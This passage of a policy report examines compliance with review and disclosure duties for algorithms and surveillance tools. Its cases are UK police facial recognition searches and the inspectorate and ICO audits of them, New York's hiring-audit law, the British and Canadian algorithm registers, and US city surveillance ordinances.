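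The Commission took 31 months from opening its proceedings to securing a text box for appeals, much longer than the eight weeks the Board took to rule on the breast cancer post after announcing the case. But the Commission can reopen its case and fine Meta if the company breaks the commitments it made in November, whereas Meta could decline the Board's advice and face only bad publicity.

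## How often review and disclosure duties are met across many organisations

Investigators examined Meta, Robodebt and ShotSpotter because something had already gone wrong. Other investigators have started from a duty and checked how a whole group of organisations carried it out. Their work gives a fairer picture than a list of scandals, but it rarely produces a failure rate because the number of organisations or decisions the duty covers is often missing.

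### Face searches by police in England and Wales

Police in England and Wales use retrospective facial recognition to compare a suspect's picture, often from a security camera or phone, with photographs in the Police National Database. The database holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office. The software lists the most similar faces, an operator checks them, and an investigating officer decides what to do about any match the operator confirms. As in New York and Detroit, the officer must treat the match as a lead and look for other evidence.

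The government has relied on these checks to answer concerns about bias. In December 2025 it disclosed that, in some circumstances, the database's algorithm was more likely to return wrong candidates from certain demographic groups. In its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, it said police were confident that their training and working practices protected the public, but it asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how police used the technology. Parallel Parliament's *Police* says the inspectors were asked to find out, among other things, whether the bias had affected anyone.

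The police inspectorate published its report on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) on 11 November 2026. According to the extracts in Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", and some did not make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the result that they took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found that staff had searched with blurred pictures or pictures of several people, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

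Police ran 291,341 of these facial recognition searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspectorate figures in CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026). Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* gives a total of about 250,000 for 2024.

The software can list a similar face even when the right person is not in the database, so the 74% is not a success rate. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* found evidence of a positive match in only 81 of 4,006 Scottish searches, or 2%. The 4,006 included some searches of a separate database of child abuse images. If English searches are at all similar, operators and officers have to discard most of what the software suggests, so a lapse in their checking matters a great deal.

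The inspectors' findings, as Bot Mutiny quotes them, do not show how common such lapses are. If operators confirm a match in 2% of searches, and officers act too hastily on one in 20 of those matches (an invented rate), about 290 people a year would be affected. At one in 200, it would be about 29. Either number could fit the phrase "a small number of cases".

The findings also do not show erosion, because investigators who did not know that a match was only intelligence may have forgotten their training or never had any. Ministers ordered the inspection because they already knew of a problem with the algorithm, so this study has some of the same selection problem as the case histories.

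Inspectors can recommend changes but cannot order a force to make them. They found that no comprehensive law governs the technology, which makes it harder for forces to know what safeguards the public needs. A week earlier, the Home Office had announced new laws and an independent watchdog for police use of such technology, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

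### The Information Commissioner's audits

One existing regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforces data protection law and can fine a police force or order it to change its practice. But the ICO can act only on problems it knows about. Home Office ministers first heard of the algorithm's bias in October 2024, while the ICO learned of it in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this "disappointing" because her office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

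The ICO has been auditing police forces in small groups, starting with South Wales and Gwent. There it found a high level of assurance that the forces had suitable procedures for protecting personal data (ICO, 2025). It then examined Essex and Leicestershire and found both good practice and areas for improvement (ICO, *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026).

In August 2026 the ICO published a report on five police forces' use of facial recognition. The ICO had made 107 recommendations, and the forces accepted all of them at least in part, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. The forces complied better when using live facial recognition than when running retrospective searches. *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll* (Muncaster, 2026) lists senior oversight,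 staff training, record keeping and checks for accuracy and bias among the weak areas.

In its November 2026 audit, the ICO rated London's Metropolitan Police "reasonable", the second highest of four grades, and made 29 recommendations. The five forces in the August report had received an average of about 21 each. An audit that covers more subjects tends to produce more recommendations, so the higher count does not show that London's police performed worse.

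The "reasonable" rating is compatible with the inspectorate's more worrying findings because the ICO says its audits focus on governance and the use of personal information, and do not assess the technology in detail. Auditors may find a sound policy and a complete training register in a force where a detective still arrests someone on the basis of a blurred photograph. The ICO had also agreed the scope of its first audit with the two forces, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit*. The five forces are only about an eighth of the 43 in England and Wales, and the ICO did not choose them at random.

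An earlier ICO investigation, published in 2021, found that none of the organisations it examined that were using live facial recognition in public places fully complied with data protection law, Local Government Lawyer reported. Full compliance is a demanding standard, which an organisation could fail by leaving one form incomplete or by ignoring the law altogether.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

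New York City's Local Law 144 requires public disclosures that outsiders can count. The law covers software employers use to score or sort candidates for jobs and promotions in the city. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and gender bias no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool in advance. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing these rules in July 2023. It can seek a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

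For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as a job applicant would. The students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, which outsiders usually cannot see. An employer that uses no such software has nothing to publish, so we cannot conclude that 95% of the employers broke the law. The numbers in the first column here are invented.

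| Employers with a tool the law covers | Share complying, if 18 of them posted an audit |
|---|---|
| 20 | 90% |
| 100 | 18% |
| 391 | 5% |

The city's definition makes this uncertainty worse. The rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several, and that it therefore has no duty to publish anything. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders cannot tell from a missing audit whether the employer broke the law or was not covered by it.

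The audits that employers did publish were mostly favourable. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment practice often treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. This may be because most tools pass the test, or because employers with poor results stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply to them.

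Unlike the students, the city's enforcement department could ask employers what software they used. The New York State Comptroller audited the department's performance in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The department relied mainly on complaints, and it received only two about these tools in two years. When auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff failed to direct three quarters of them correctly.

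The department had also checked 32 companies on its own initiative and found one case of non-compliance. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases, though they had no power to rule on them. The gap suggests that the department's low figure was due to how it checked, and that candidates could not rely on the department to notice a missing audit. Few candidates could have complained, since someone who never receives a notice may not know that software scored them.

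### Public registers in Britain and Canada

Governments have also promised to publish records of the algorithms they use. Britain introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021. An organisation fills in a template with what a tool does, what data it uses and how people oversee it, and the government publishes the completed template. Participation was voluntary at first. Public bodies had published fewer than ten records when the government announced in February 2024 that the standard would become mandatory for its departments.

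The total then rose slowly. In *Use of AI in Government* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025. That was still few, given that 37% of the 87 public bodies answering an earlier National Audit Office survey said they had deployed AI. The two figures can't be turned into a compliance rate because one body can have many tools, the survey included bodies that the requirement did not yet cover, and the standard applies only to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them.

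The announcement probably contributed to the increase, though critics in Parliament and the press were also pressing departments to publish. The requirement is government policy, and there is no fine for departments that ignore it. A count of records also doesn't reflect their contents, so the benefits department's record of its advances model, with 17 fields withheld, counts the same as a complete one.

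Canada's requirement has been mandatory for longer. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. Before launching one, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that rates the system from level I (little or no impact) to level IV (very high impact). It must then publish the result. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision, so a department that underestimates a system's impact can avoid human review.

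In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University and her colleagues released the *TAG Register*, a list of 303 automated tools in Canadian government that they had compiled from public documents, news reports and other sources. At that time the government had published about 20 impact assessments.

As in New York, not every missing assessment is a breach. The directive does not cover systems developed before April 2020 or tools that play no part in administrative decisions, and some entries on the list were pilots or projects that had ended. To find the real compliance rate, someone would have to check which of the 303 entries needed an assessment. Still, anyone who consulted only the official collection would have missed most of the automation that researchers found in public sources.

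### City ordinances on surveillance technology

More than 20 American cities and counties require elected officials to approve surveillance technology before police or other departments use it. Under these laws, a department usually has to submit a proposed policy and an assessment of the technology's effects, and then report on its use every year. New York's POST Act does not require elected officials' approval.

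Oakland, California, adds an expert review by its Privacy Advisory Commission, whose members are volunteers from outside the city government. The commission reviews each proposal in public and advises the council before it votes. It cannot veto a purchase, but council members do not have to rely on the police to explain what they are buying. Residents can also ask a court to enforce the ordinance.

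Researchers have mostly compared what these laws require, not how often departments obey them. *Local Surveillance Oversight Ordinances* (Chivukula and Takemoto, 2021) compares the texts of 16 ordinances, which differ in which technologies they cover, who reviews a proposal and whether residents can sue. The comparison can help a city draft a better ordinance, but it cannot show whether police in those places had bought surveillance technology without permission.

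*Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2019) examined how Seattle carried out its 2017 surveillance ordinance and surveyed the rules in five other cities. In some cases, city employees described a technology for public review without recognising that it relied on algorithms or machine learning. The employees had met the duty to disclose, but residents reading the documents would not have learned that software was making some of the judgements. A survey that only counted completed documents would have recorded these cases as successes.

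No study in this group gives the share of surveillance technologies in use that went through the required approval. To calculate it, researchers would need a list of the technologies police use from a source other than the police. Project NOLA's alerts in New Orleans show how much an official list can leave out.

### Enforcers, deadlines and penalties

These duties differ in who can enforce them and what consequences enforcement has for the organisation. The table also includes British public bodies' general duty to answer freedom of information requests, because the ICO has measured the Metropolitan Police's compliance with it more than once.

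| Duty | Enforcer | Deadline | Penalty | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further enquiries after a police face match, England and Wales | No dedicated one; HMICFRS can recommend | Before officers act | None specific to the check | Some investigators did not do enough |
| Data protection in police face recognition | ICO | Continuous | Orders and fines | 107 recommendations for five forces |
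| Freedom of information, Britain | ICO | Usually 20 working days | An order, then possible contempt of court | London's police still below an acceptable level |
| Hiring audits, New York City | City department | Audit within the year before use | Up to $1,500 per violation | 18 of 391 employers posted one |
| Algorithm records, Britain | None outside government | None at first | None | 33 records by January 2025 |
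| Impact assessments, Canada | Treasury Board, within government | Before launch | Internal measures | About 20 assessments; 303 known tools, many perhaps exempt |
| Council approval of surveillance technology, Oakland | Council, and residents through the courts | Before use | Court order | No rate |

Having an enforcer does not seem to be enough to ensure compliance. New York's hiring law has a named enforcer, a deadline and a fine, yet the students found few audits and the city found almost no breaches. The fine had little effect because the department rarely looked for violations and employers could decide whether the law applied to them. It is also small enough that a large company might risk a $1,500 fine rather than publish evidence that its software disadvantages women, though repeated violations would cost more.

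Breaches of freedom of information law are easier to detect because the person who made the request knows when the answer is late. They can complain to the ICO with a copy of the request and its date, and the ICO can see the breach without access to the police's computers. A job applicant or a person whose face police have searched usually has no such evidence. This may explain why the ICO could act against London's police over late answers but learned of a biased algorithm only when the Home Office told it.

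The comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one feature because the duties apply to different organisations in different countries, and investigators measured compliance in different ways. Britain's algorithm register allows a before-and-after comparison within one country, but the requirement changed while public interest in AI was growing.

### Measuring the same organisation twice

Few of these studies have the earlier measurements needed to show that compliance declined over time. The police inspection and the students' study of hiring audits each cover a single period. The state comptroller re-examined companies that the city had already checked, but comparing the two reviews shows how thoroughly each set of auditors looked, not how the companies' behaviour changed.

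The ICO's oversight of freedom of information at the Metropolitan Police is a rare case in which an outside body measured the same duty twice. The ICO served the force with an enforcement notice in May 2024, and the force complied with it. In March 2026 the regulator served another. According to the ICO's *Metropolitan Police Service* (2026), performance had improved somewhat but was still not acceptable. A single visit in 2026 might have suggested decline rather than slow improvement. The case covers only one force and a general duty to answer requests, so it is weak evidence about face recognition.

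Seattle law requires the city's Inspector General for Public Safety to review every year how police use approved surveillance technologies, so a reader can compare one year's account of a licence plate reader with the next. These reviews cover only one city, which has an unusually strong ordinance. No comparable reviews exist for the 43 police forces in England and Wales, though inspectors could create them by examining a random sample of face searches at each force and doing the same two years later.
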